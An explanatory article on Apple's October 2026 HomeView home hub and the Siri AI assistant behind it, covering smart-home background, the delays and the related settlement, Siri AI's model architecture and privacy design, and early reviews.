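# Apple HomeView and Siri AI in the home: the October 2026 launch

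## Apple's home products and the smart home before 2024

On 13 October 2026 Apple announced HomeView, a $299 device for the home with a 7-inch touchscreen, a speaker base and a camera that recognises the people who live there. It controls lights, locks and thermostats, and it runs Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple announced a new HomePod mini speaker and a new Apple TV 4K box the same day. HomeView went on sale on 13 November.

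Apple had by then worked on the connected home for about a decade "without major success", according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026). The reasons are easier to understand with some knowledge of what the devices do and how a spoken request reaches a lamp.

### Assistants, speakers, displays and hubs

A voice assistant is a program that interprets spoken requests and answers or acts on them. Apple's is Siri, Amazon's is Alexa, and Google's was Google Assistant for years. A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo or Apple's HomePod, is an internet-connected loudspeaker with microphones that runs a voice assistant.

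A smart display is a smart speaker with a screen, which gives people a second way to control the home that some prefer. In *I've been a smart home user for 10 years*, Bhutani (2026) recalled the appeal of turning off the lights with a tap on a new Google Nest Hub instead of shouting at a speaker or pulling out a phone.

A smart home hub is a device that stays in the home and links and controls connected products such as lights, locks, thermostats and cameras. A phone can also control a lamp, but it leaves the house with its owner. According to Apple's support pages, a household needs a hub to control its accessories from elsewhere, share control of them with other people, and automate them.

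One device often fills several of these roles. HomePod mini is both a smart speaker and a hub. Apple TV, which plugs into a television, is a hub but not a speaker, and HomeView is a smart display and a hub. A home can have more than one hub. One handles remote access and the rest stay on standby in case it disconnects, as The Ambient's *For Apple Home access you'll need an Apple TV* explains.

### From the microphone to the lamp

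A HomePod's microphones pick up sound all the time, and software on the speaker checks it for the phrase "Hey Siri". The speaker sends nothing to Apple's servers until it recognises the phrase, according to Apple's *HomePod arrives February 9, available to order this Friday* (2018). *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) documents that Amazon's Echo checks for its wake word twice. The Echo's own software gives a possible wake word a certainty score between 0.0 and 1.0, and Amazon's cloud then runs a separate detection before it answers.

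When someone asks Siri to switch off the "hall light", Apple's servers receive the audio and must identify the lamp. The audio alone is not enough, because "hall light" is a name that the owner typed into the Home app, Apple's app for controlling connected products. According to Apple's *HomeKit communication security*, Siri therefore receives the names of the home's rooms, accessories and scenes (groups of settings that one command triggers), but not the household's identity.

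The instruction then travels to the lamp through HomeKit, the software framework that lets connected products work with Apple's devices. HomeKit includes the HomeKit Accessory Protocol, which governs the messages between an Apple device and an accessory. When the owner first set up the lamp, they entered an eight-digit code from its manufacturer, and the phone and the lamp exchanged cryptographic keys. Each time an Apple device contacts the lamp afterwards, the two use those keys to authenticate each other and encrypt their messages.

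The lamp may instead use Matter, an industry standard that lets a single product work with Apple's, Amazon's and Google's systems. The owner's iPhone issues a certificate to each Apple device and accessory in the home, and they present these certificates to one another when they communicate. The person in the hallway notices no difference, but the manufacturer does not have to build a Matter lamp around Apple's own protocol.

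Apple requires a hub to add any Matter accessory to the Home app. Some Matter products communicate over Thread, a low-power wireless network for small devices. These also need either a hub with a Thread radio or another company's border router, which connects the Thread network to the rest of the home.

The hub also relays commands sent from outside the home. If the owner uses an iPhone on a train to control a lamp, the phone encrypts the command and sends it to the hub, which forwards it to the lamp using the HomeKit protocol or Matter. At home, the phone can contact a HomeKit lamp directly.

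### Fixed commands and language models

The hard step in this sequence is turning the words into an instruction, and older assistants do it very differently from newer ones. *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022), a survey, describes the older method. Speech recognition first produces text. A classifier then assigns the whole sentence to an "intent" from a set that developers defined in advance. Finally, slot filling labels the words that carry the details. In *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), an account of a toolkit for building voice assistants, the intent for switching on a light is SwitchLightOn, which has a slot for the room, such as "kitchen". The hall light command needs a corresponding intent for switching off, with "hall" as the room.

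The classifier learns from examples rather than matching exact phrases, so a good one will send "switch the hall light off" and "hall light off, please" to the same intent. But it can only choose from a list of intents that people have written. Amazon ran into this limit early. According to *Just ASK* (2017), a paper on Alexa's design, Amazon's own engineering teams wanted new voice features far faster than its language experts could add them. The company responded with a kit that let other developers define intents and slots themselves.

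Siri appears to have been harder to extend. MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost* cites John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, who recalled that Siri was built around a single large database and that engineers needed weeks to add anything new to it. Burkey left Apple in 2016 after less than two years there, so his account is evidence about Siri's early design but not necessarily about later versions. The New York Times still classed Siri with Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems", which understand a finite list of requests and tell the user they cannot help with anything else.

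A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict and generate words, which enables it to interpret sentences that no developer planned for. *AdaHome* (2026), a study of home assistants that run on small local models, classifies commands as direct, indirect or ambiguous. "Turn on bedroom light" is direct because it names both the device and the action. "The room is too hot" is indirect because the assistant has to infer that it should adjust the thermostat or the air conditioning. "I want to relax" is ambiguous because the right response depends on the speaker's preferences. An assistant with fixed intents handles the direct command well, but it can handle the indirect one only if a developer anticipated it, whereas a language model has a fair chance of working out what the speaker wants.

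*MiCU* (2026), a paper on the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi's home products, gives an example of how the older, rule-based approach can fail on a simple request. Rule-based systems match the user's words to the names of devices and actions, so a request to make a lamp brighter can lead them to a "Bright" mode that the lamp does not have. A language model interprets the same request as an instruction to turn up the brightness.

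Language models also have drawbacks. Xiaomi's tests also showed that a general-purpose model had limited performance on home commands without further adaptation. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) finds that calling a large model for every request is unreliable, slow and expensive, and proposes storing and reusing the commands for common subtasks. A model that writes its own commands can also invent one, a new kind of error for assistants, which usually fail by refusing when their intents are fixed. One earlier system that *AdaHome* reviews guards against this with a rule-based controller that validates the model's actions.

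*Trail* (2026) describes another design, in which the model scores existing options instead of writing commands. It chooses a room first, then a device in that room, and then an operation. However an assistant interprets a request, it must select a real device and an operation that the device supports. The instruction still reaches a lamp through HomeKit or Matter, so a better language model doesn't help a household whose lamp works with neither.

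### Apple's products and its rivals' head start

Apple bought the start-up that made Siri and put the assistant on the iPhone some years before Alexa existed, but it was late to release a smart speaker. According to Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)*, Alexa appeared in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016, and both soon surpassed Siri. In 2014 Apple introduced HomeKit, which Fortune (2016) called its first significant step towards the smart home. But HomeKit was software for people who already had an iPhone, while that same year Amazon began selling a speaker that anyone in the room could talk to.

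HomeKit had no app of its own for its first two years. Digital Trends' *Apple announces a new Home app for HomeKit* describes how manufacturers were slow to release compatible products and owners needed separate apps for their locks and thermostats. Apple (2016) announced the Home app on 13 June 2016 as part of iOS 10, a free update that autumn. The app put every accessory in one place, let users group accessories into scenes, and could trigger them by time of day, location or another action. Apple TV served as the hub for remote control and automation, and iOS 10 let an iPad do the same, according to MacRumors' *Here's the New 'Home' App for Controlling HomeKit Devices in iOS 10* (2016). Apple expected nearly 100 products to adopt HomeKit that year. Pullen (2016), in *Apple Is Making a Hail Mary Play to Save the Smart Home*, saw the app as an attempt to shore up Apple's position while Amazon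 and Google pressed ahead.

Apple announced HomePod, its first smart speaker, in June 2017 and promised it for December, but missed that date, according to MacStories' *Apple Announces HomePod Available to Order This Friday*. HomePod went on sale in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia on 9 February 2018, at $349. Apple presented it mainly as a music speaker, with seven tweeters and a design meant for Apple Music subscribers. It was also a home hub that could control "hundreds" of accessories.

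By the time HomePod arrived, Amazon had a lead of more than three years. Shortly before then, MIT Technology Review reported that people had bought tens of millions of Alexa devices since 2014 and that Amazon was thought to account for about 70 percent of US unit sales of voice-controlled devices. Google Home speakers had sold in the millions. Fortune later reported that Amazon had sold about 47 million Echo devices and that Alexa received an average of 130 million questions a day.

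Apple addressed the HomePod's price in October 2020 by introducing the HomePod mini at $99, less than a third of the first HomePod's launch price, and began selling it in the week of 16 November (Apple, 2020). It also served as a home hub, could tell household members apart by voice, and carried intercom messages between rooms. AppleInsider's *Apple releases $99 HomePod mini smart speaker* noted earlier reports that Apple was considering a cheaper model to lift weak sales and market share.

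The remaining releases before 2024 were mostly improvements to the hubs. An Apple TV 4K followed in October 2022 at $129, or $149 with Thread, according to Intego. A second-generation HomePod, which added a Thread radio, came out in 2023. Apple also rebuilt the Home app's underlying software in late 2022, but the upgrade went so badly that Apple had to withdraw it and release it again in March 2023, according to reports collected in MacRumors' *Apple Home*.

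### Why Apple trailed

Analysts in The Straits Times said Apple faced two major hurdles in the home. Its devices had to work with a range of other companies' products, and Siri had a limited ability to give useful answers. Herrera (2026) also blamed Siri in *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*, and added that Amazon and Google had started earlier and sold cheaper hardware.

The shortage of compatible products had a lot to do with HomeKit's certification requirements. During setup, an iPhone checks that an accessory is certified under MFi, Apple's licensing programme for accessory makers. Until iOS 11.3, released in 2018, accessories needed a dedicated authentication chip; after that, Apple accepted a software equivalent. These requirements gave makers of cheap light bulbs a reason to support Alexa first. Matter has since weakened this obstacle, even for some products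 people already owned. In December 2022, the accessory maker Eve began adding Matter to its existing plugs and sensors through a firmware update. But a household without a HomePod or an Apple TV still had to buy one to add a Matter product to Apple's app.

The effect of price is harder to judge. At $349, the first HomePod was expensive for people who weren't sure they wanted a smart speaker, a problem that HomePod mini largely fixed. Apple has still stayed at the upper end of the market, and HomeView costs $100 more than Amazon's Echo Show 8. Apple reports its home products in the same revenue line as its watches and headphones, so outsiders cannot tell how many sales it has lost because of price and how many because of a weak assistant.

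Neither Matter nor a $99 speaker could fix Siri's weaknesses. Siri could handle requests that suit fixed intents, such as switching off a hall light. When it answers a harder request poorly on a phone, the user can open an app or search the web. A speaker without a screen offers neither option, so Siri's poor answers did more damage on speakers than on phones. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Apple's earlier home efforts had failed "because Siri was not good". That probably gives too little weight to Amazon's head start, but it explains why Apple would tie its next home device so closely to a new version of Siri.

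## Why the hub waited two years for a new Siri, 2024 to early 2026

Apple previewed that new version on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual conference for developers. The new Siri was part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI models and features. Apple was also secretly developing a home hub. According to later reports, the company hoped to launch the hub in March 2025, at about the time it expected to finish the new Siri. The new Siri did not reach users until September 2026, and HomeView followed two months later.

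### What Apple previewed in June 2024

Apple promised that Siri would gain personal context, the ability to use a person's messages, calendar, photos and apps to answer a request. Siri would also gain onscreen awareness, which would let it use what was on the screen, and it would carry out tasks within and across apps.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, later gave Ulanoff the example of a user who asks Siri for the podcast that a colleague sent (*This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, 2025). The colleague may have texted or emailed it, so Siri has to search a semantic index, a catalogue of the user's content that software can search by meaning as well as by exact words. To play the episode, Siri then needs an app intent, an action that an app's developer has made available to the rest of the system.

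Apple delivered some of the Siri improvements it showed that day. Users could type requests, and Siri became better at following a conversation and understanding people who misspoke. But Apple did not deliver the abilities that the podcast request depends on. It still advertised the smarter Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, according to the lawsuit described in Fortune (2026).

### The postponement of March 2025

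A working version of the hub existed by the autumn of 2024. MacRumors' *Apple's Long-Delayed HomeView Was Already Being Tested in 2024* (2026) reports that the device underwent regulatory testing that October, citing a document from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that authorises radio equipment. The test unit ran version 18 software, the same generation as that year's iPhone software, iOS 18.

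Most of what the public knew about the hub before its launch came from Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter who relies largely on unnamed sources. In November 2024 he reported that Apple was aiming for March 2025 (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why HomeView couldn't launch until now*). By 10 February 2025 the hub was still "months away" (MacRumors, 2025, *Apple's Rumored Smart Home Hub Still 'Months Away' From Shipping*). Gurman expected it to center on Siri, Apple Intelligence and HomeKit.

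On 7 March Apple postponed the Siri features. TidBITS's *Apple Delays "More Personalized" Siri* reprints the company's statement to John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball. Apple said that the work would "take us longer than we thought" and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year", which it later confirmed meant 2026. It also took down a video advertisement for them. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that executives called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing" in a staff meeting.

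### Federighi's two architectures

Apple gave a technical reason three months later, in June 2025. Federighi told interviewers Ulanoff and Spoonauer that Apple had planned two versions of the software design behind the new Siri, which he called V1 and V2 (Spoonauer, 2025, *Apple WWDC Interview*).

V1 was working shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple used it for the videos it showed there. Federighi said the company was confident that it could release the features by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months getting V1 to work with more app intents and to search better. It improved, but not enough to meet Apple's standard, and Federighi blamed the limits of its design. In spring 2025 Apple decided to move from V1 to V2.

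Federighi described V2 as "a deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple had wanted all along. V2 built on V1, which he called "sort of half of the V2 architecture", and extended the same work across all of Siri. He said this more uniform design improved Siri's quality and made it more capable.

Federighi did not explain what the other half of V1 was or describe the models involved. One plausible reading is that V1 placed new components beside the older Siri, with its fixed list of commands, and that V2 removed the division. Such a mixed design could easily fail on requests that need both parts.

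The change probably involved more than adding a large language model, because V1 already had one. MacRumors (2025) reports that Federighi told The Wall Street Journal in a separate interview that the 2024 videos showed "real working software" with a large language model. He was responding to Gruber's charge that Apple's presentation was "not a demo" but "a concept video", which a reader quotes below the TidBITS article.

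Both men could be partly right. A feature can work once for a recording and still fail too often to release to millions of people, each with their own messages and apps. Federighi described this kind of gap in his account of V1. However, Apple already faced lawsuits over the features when he gave that account, and viewers cannot tell from a recorded video how many attempts it took.

In June 2025, Apple had V2 running internally, but it was not yet good enough to release. Federighi refused to give a release date until it was. Siri AI, the assistant Apple eventually released, also used Google's Gemini technology under a later agreement.

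### The hub's launch date slips

The hub was delayed along with Siri. According to Gurman, Apple had planned to announce the hub's operating system alongside new hardware in March 2025. BGR's *Apple's homeOS 26 Software Is Still Coming Despite Missing WWDC* (2025) relays his explanation that the Siri delay left Apple without a March event, so it put off the home software too.

Apple kept working on the hub, code-named J490. In March 2025, AppleInsider reported that some employees were taking it home to test. It attributed the later launch only partly to Siri. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected mass production in the second half of 2025. By late July, though, Gurman had moved his forecast for the release to spring 2026, according to Apple World Today's *Perhaps we might see a 'HomePad' smart home device this year* (2025).

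That date slipped as well. On 9 March, Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had intended to release the hub that month, when it hoped the new Siri would be ready, but had postponed it until later in the year. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described the assistant as integral to the device's interface.

### The lawsuit over the advertised features

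Apple had never announced the hub, so its delay broke no public promise, but Apple had advertised the Siri features to people deciding whether to buy a phone. Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action over those features in March 2025, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and seven related cases joined it there, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*.

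The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. Their complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iPhone users could get up to $95 per device*, alleged that Apple had misled people into buying iPhones by promoting AI features that did not exist and would not exist "for two or more years". Commercials, for example, showed the actress Bella Ramsey using an upgraded Siri that no customer had, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple agrees $250m settlement over Siri class action lawsuit*.

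Apple replied that none of the plaintiffs had identified the advertisement or statement that influenced them. It also argued that it had delivered almost all of the 22 Apple Intelligence features, except Siri's personal context and app intents, according to iDrop News' *Do You Qualify?*. But counting features gives custom emoji the same weight as personal context. Axios had judged in March 2025 that the missing parts were what made Apple's strategy compelling.

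Apple agreed to settle in December 2025, and the parties filed the terms on 5 May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, IBTimes UK (2026) reports. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that a trial carried risks, partly because Apple had marketed the phones through so many channels. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the advertisements were false.

US residents can claim if they bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. They do not need a receipt (Levine, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*, 2026). The claims website opened on 21 September 2026, and the deadline is 21 December (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026).

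The base payment is $25 per phone, and it can rise to $95 if few people claim. The settlement covers about 36 million phones, so if every owner claimed, the fund would provide less than $7 for each. The lawyers evidently expect fewer claims. In November they estimated that claimants would probably receive at least $61 per phone unless claims rose sharply, with no payments before 2027 (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). At $61 each, the fund could pay for at most about 4.1 million phones, or 11 percent of those eligible, and legal fees will reduce that number.

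### Apple's explanation for the late hub

Apple spoke publicly about the hub's timing only after it had announced HomeView. On 20 October 2026, Christoffel reported that executives presented Siri AI, with its personal context and conversational abilities, as essential to the product. Schwarzenbach's *Apple HomeView* (2026), published on a German Apple news site, attributes the remarks to an interview with The Verge. AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026) reported the same day that executives also called Siri AI the "magic" of HomeView.

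Schwarzenbach treats the interview as official confirmation that Siri caused the delay, but the remark he quotes is weaker than that. Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of product marketing for AI, said it was great that people could ask Siri in a completely natural way to change the temperature on a thermostat. This explains why Siri AI is useful in a home, but doesn't show when the rest of the device was ready. By the day HomeView went on sale, executives were giving a broader account. AppleInsider's *Designing HomeView was a hard but fun journey, says Apple* (2026) reports that they described the product as the result of years of design work on audio, privacy and Siri AI.

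The FCC document is better evidence about dates because it predates any need to explain a delay. It proves that a version of the device existed in October 2024 and was far enough along for regulatory testing. MacRumors called it the clearest evidence yet that Siri AI's delay held up HomeView, but that is an inference. The tests do not establish that the software was finished, that a factory was ready to build the product, or why Apple waited.

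mobiFlip's *Der Apple HomeView war schon 2024 „fertig"* (2026) goes further and concludes that HomeView had been finished since 2024. It points to the device's A18 chip, which Apple used in that year's iPhones. The chip does suggest a hardware design from about that time, although manufacturers also choose older chips to save money. Employees were still testing the hub at home in March 2025, so "finished" is probably too strong.

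HomeView shipped with software version 26.5, which was about six months old, and buyers had to install an update during setup, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases Updated HomeView Software 27.2 Before Launch* (2026). MacDailyNews' *Apple's HomeView software indicates how long the company delayed its release* (2026) reports that the update contains a hidden graphic labelled "HomeView Software 26". Apple's version numbers jumped from 18 to 26 in autumn 2025 and reached 27 a year later, so the graphic suggests that Apple once planned to release HomeView between those dates. This fits Bloomberg's report of a March 2026 target.

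MacDailyNews also repeats reports that finished units sat in warehouses for most of a year. The factory software makes this less likely, because the iPhone counterpart of version 26.5 came out on 11 May 2026. Units carrying it had probably waited only about six months, unless Apple had updated older stock. Even so, Apple seems to have been loading software onto HomeViews before it announced Siri AI on 8 June.

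The strongest support for Apple's account comes from reporting before the launch. Bloomberg linked the hub's delays to Siri well before Apple had a product to promote, and the hub's revised launch dates followed Siri's. But most of this reporting traces back to one news organisation and its unnamed sources, so the many articles that repeat it are not independent confirmation. The hub was also already late in February 2025, a month before Apple announced the Siri delay. Apple may have known by then that Siri was in trouble, or the hub may have had problems of its own. Siri was very probably the main cause of the wait, but the evidence does not rule out others.

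Apple could have launched a hub earlier with the old Siri. Amazon and Google had sold smart displays for years with assistants that followed fixed commands. But a similar product from Apple would have been hard to sell. In March 2025 a TidBITS writer who had several HomePods trusted Siri only with lights, timers, reminders and music, and it sometimes got even those wrong. Apple evidently preferred to sell no hub until it had a better assistant. It made a similar choice in the European Union, where, as Schwarzenbach points out, it is offering neither Siri AI nor HomeView for now.

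## How Siri AI works and how it performed on its release

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration that would give the new Siri stronger language models. They said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of large language models, and Google also uses the name for its chatbot app and its assistant.

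Neither Apple nor Google disclosed the terms of their deal. Bloomberg had reported in late 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year (Bloomberg, *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026).

### The announcement of 8 June

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 at WWDC. It had presented much of it at the same conference two years earlier. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) pointed out that Apple's rivals had meanwhile moved on to agents, which write code, search complex files and handle other workplace tasks.

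After the dispute over its 2024 videos, Apple took more care to show that the demonstrations were real. Greg Joswiak, the company's head of marketing, told Long (2026), in *Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI*, that Apple had filmed them somewhat in advance, with the person and the phone side by side so that viewers could see they were genuine. Developers also received a test version on the day of the keynote. Nine days later Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated the keynote demonstrations with questions about the tester's own life, which nobody outside Apple had been able to do with the features shown in 2024.

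Apple (2026) presented three main abilities of Siri AI. Personal context lets it use the user's own data, such as a hotel confirmation number in an old email. With onscreen awareness, a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner can ask Siri AI what to bring, then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. World knowledge lets it answer general questions, such as when the next solar eclipse will be, by looking up current information on the web.

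### Following one request

In one of Apple's examples, a user asks Siri to find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. The user might say, "Find the restaurant Maya told me about, and remind me tomorrow to book it." Apple has explained what the main parts of the system do, but not always how one part passes work to another, so the order of some steps is an inference.

The phone first turns the sound into words. Federighi told reporters on 8 June that models on the device handle speech, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. But some devices send the audio to Apple's servers, which do not store it unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri, according to the July 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. A device's Siri settings show whether it processes speech itself.

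The request then reaches the System Orchestrator, the software that coordinates everything else. Here it has to arrange a search and a reminder. The old Siri would have needed a matching intent for each. Siri AI can use a language model to work out what the user wants, and the orchestrator gives it access to the user's content and apps.

The orchestrator looks for Maya's message using the semantic index in Spotlight, Apple's search function. The index searches by meaning, so it can find the message even if Maya wrote "you have to try the noodles at Kiln" and never used the word "restaurant". The index works entirely on the device, so Apple does not need a copy of the user's messages for this search.

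Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight. If Maya sent her recommendation through an unconnected app, Siri AI may not find it, however good its language model is. In a comment below MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), a reader who tried the June test version on an iPhone 16 Pro Max found the new Siri impressive but thought it had trouble drawing information from third-party apps.

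A model then has to read the search results. A small model on the phone can probably pick out the name from one clear message, but the task is harder if Maya has mentioned eight restaurants since the spring and disliked three of them. MacRumors reports that the orchestrator chooses between the device and the cloud based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. Apple has not said what the threshold is or what share of requests leave the device.

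When a request goes to the cloud, some personal data can go with it. Apple says in a privacy document dated 14 September 2026 that the system identifies the data a model needs to help with the request. For the restaurant, that presumably means a few of Maya's messages rather than the whole index. Joswiak told Long that Apple keeps personal information on the device, but that it sometimes has to go to the cloud.

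Users can check some of this in the Apple Intelligence Report, which logs the requests that an iPhone, iPad or Mac sends to Apple's servers. They can open the report in the device's privacy settings and export it as a file.

For information that isn't in Maya's messages, such as whether the restaurant is open on Mondays, Siri AI uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, a source of current information that Federighi said the company had built over many years. The model bases its answer on what the service returns, which should make it less likely to rely on outdated facts from its training.

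The last step is to create the reminder. The orchestrator uses the App Toolbox to access the actions that apps offer, called app intents, which Apple's first attempt at the new Siri also depended on. Siri AI selects the action for creating a reminder and supplies the text and date, and the Reminders app carries out the action with its own code. An action normally has 30 seconds to finish, although developers can now allow more time for long ones. A model on the device then produces the voice that tells the user it is done.

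This design limits Siri AI to the actions that an app's developer has provided, which also limits the damage from a misunderstanding. Siri AI might set the reminder for the wrong day, but it can't perform an action that the Reminders app doesn't have.

### Five models

Several models share this work. Apple describes a family of five, which it calls its third generation.

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
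|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own servers | Everyday server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that require the model to use tools |

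AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, more than a phone can comfortably keep in its working memory. Apple therefore stores the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps its photos, and loads only the parts that a request needs, so between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters are active at a time.

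Many large models also use only some of their parameters at once, but they select a new set for every token (a word or piece of a word). Flash storage is too slow to load a new set that often. Apple's model selects a set when it first processes the request and changes it only occasionally while generating the answer. A large share of the parameters stays loaded throughout, which reduces how much data the phone has to move.

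Only some devices that run Siri AI can run this larger model. At the June announcement, Apple listed these as the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, the Vision Pro headset with an M5 chip, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The iPhone 16 runs Siri AI without the new voices or the improved dictation.

### Private Cloud Compute

The three server models run on Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the device. Apple designed it so that even its administrators cannot look at users' data. Administrators of an ordinary cloud service usually have some way to do so, even if the provider promises not to look.

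Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. "Stateless computation" means a server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. "Enforceable guarantees" means the technology must enforce the promises, so they do not depend on company policy. "No privileged runtime access" rules out special access for Apple's staff, even during an emergency repair. "Non-targetability" means an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" lets outside researchers check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

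The user's device sends data only to servers whose software carries Apple's cryptographic approval. Apple still collects limited information about each request, such as its approximate size, the features involved and how long it took. The company says this information does not reveal the request's content and that it does not link the information to the user's account.

Until 2026 Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro needs Nvidia's graphics processors, and Apple arranged to use them in Google's cloud. Apple doesn't control the building or make the hardware there, so it has to protect the data by other means. One is confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a sealed-off area. Nvidia says the system can also prove cryptographically, before the equipment receives any sensitive data, that nobody has tampered with it.

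Apple did not consider confidential computing sufficient by itself. It keeps a permanent ledger of all Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to add a compromised machine unnoticed. For the components that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or hacked supplier should not be able to deceive a user's phone alone.

Most of this is Apple's own description of its system. The company promised to publish the software for inspection and give security researchers access to live servers, which would make its claims unusually easy to test. But Apple wrote in June that the servers in Google's cloud would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so some protections were missing when the first testers began using Siri AI. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that an updated security guide was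 due later in the year and that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's.

### What Google supplies and what it receives

In June, Federighi said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." He said that Apple did not use the models Google offers its customers or the code in Google's apps, and did not base its answers on Google Search. This is compatible with the January statement that Apple's models would be based on Gemini, because Federighi was talking about Google's finished products, while the January statement concerned the underlying technology.

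At the same briefing, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple trained all the models except AFM 3 Cloud Pro on its own data, then refined them with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. It can transfer a good deal of ability without the developer copying the stronger model. MacRumors called Google's contribution "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) later attributed this wording to Subramanya, but it is MacRumors' own.

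The origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro is less clear. It could be a heavily modified Gemini model or one that Apple and Google trained from scratch, and Apple's public statements fit either. Subramanya said that it was similar in quality to Google's most advanced Gemini models, but did not include it when he explained how Apple had refined the others. Joswiak told Long that the Apple Foundation Models were "entirely new". Apple also states that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" before they were specialised, but does not identify that foundation.

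Apple trained the models on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs for AI, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres.

AppleInsider (2026) reported in January that Google had confirmed it would receive no user data under the deal. Federighi repeated the assurance in June, saying that requests are "never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Some requests nevertheless pass through machines that Google owns, and they stay unreadable to Google only if the encryption and sealed-off processing work as Apple describes. Apple does send Google an image if a user chooses Google's image search when asking Siri about a picture.

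Apple and Google have disclosed little about the commercial side. InfoQ listed the financial terms, computing capacity and data centre locations as unknown.

### Apple's own evaluation

Apple published some test results with the models in June. In-house graders compared the new models' answers with those of Apple's 2025 models, but the published results included no comparisons with competitors' models.

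On general text questions, the graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on almost a third. The gap was wider for the main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, which they preferred on 64.7 percent of prompts, compared with 8.7 percent for the older model. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10 percent.

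These numbers show that Apple's models got much better within a year. But the 2025 models were easy to beat, and a preference score does not show how often an answer was wrong. The graders also did not test whether Siri AI could find a message or complete a task in an app. Apple promised benchmark results in a technical report later that summer, but as of August it had not published any, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*.

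### Tests of the released assistant

Apple released Siri AI to the public in the week of 14 September 2026 with iOS 27 and the matching software for iPads, Macs and Apple Watches. Its use of personal context is hard for outsiders to test, because only a phone's owner knows whether an answer about its contents is right. Most of the early evidence therefore comes from reviewers who used their own data.

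David Pogue, a technology journalist who had used the test version all summer, ran the best-known trial. He gave the finished version 125 requests to see how often it handled them correctly. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion that it was "a life changer" and could replace most Google searches and chatbot conversations. Christoffel's *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026) presented the trial largely as a list of ideas to try.

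Pogue's requests varied a lot in difficulty. "What's my driver's license number?" has a single correct answer, which he could check against the card in his wallet. To answer "What are people waiting on me for?", Siri AI has to identify which messages still need a reply, and a user might never notice one it missed. Pogue also chose the questions and judged the answers himself, after a summer of learning how to phrase his requests. His trial is good evidence of how much Siri AI can do, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail for other users.

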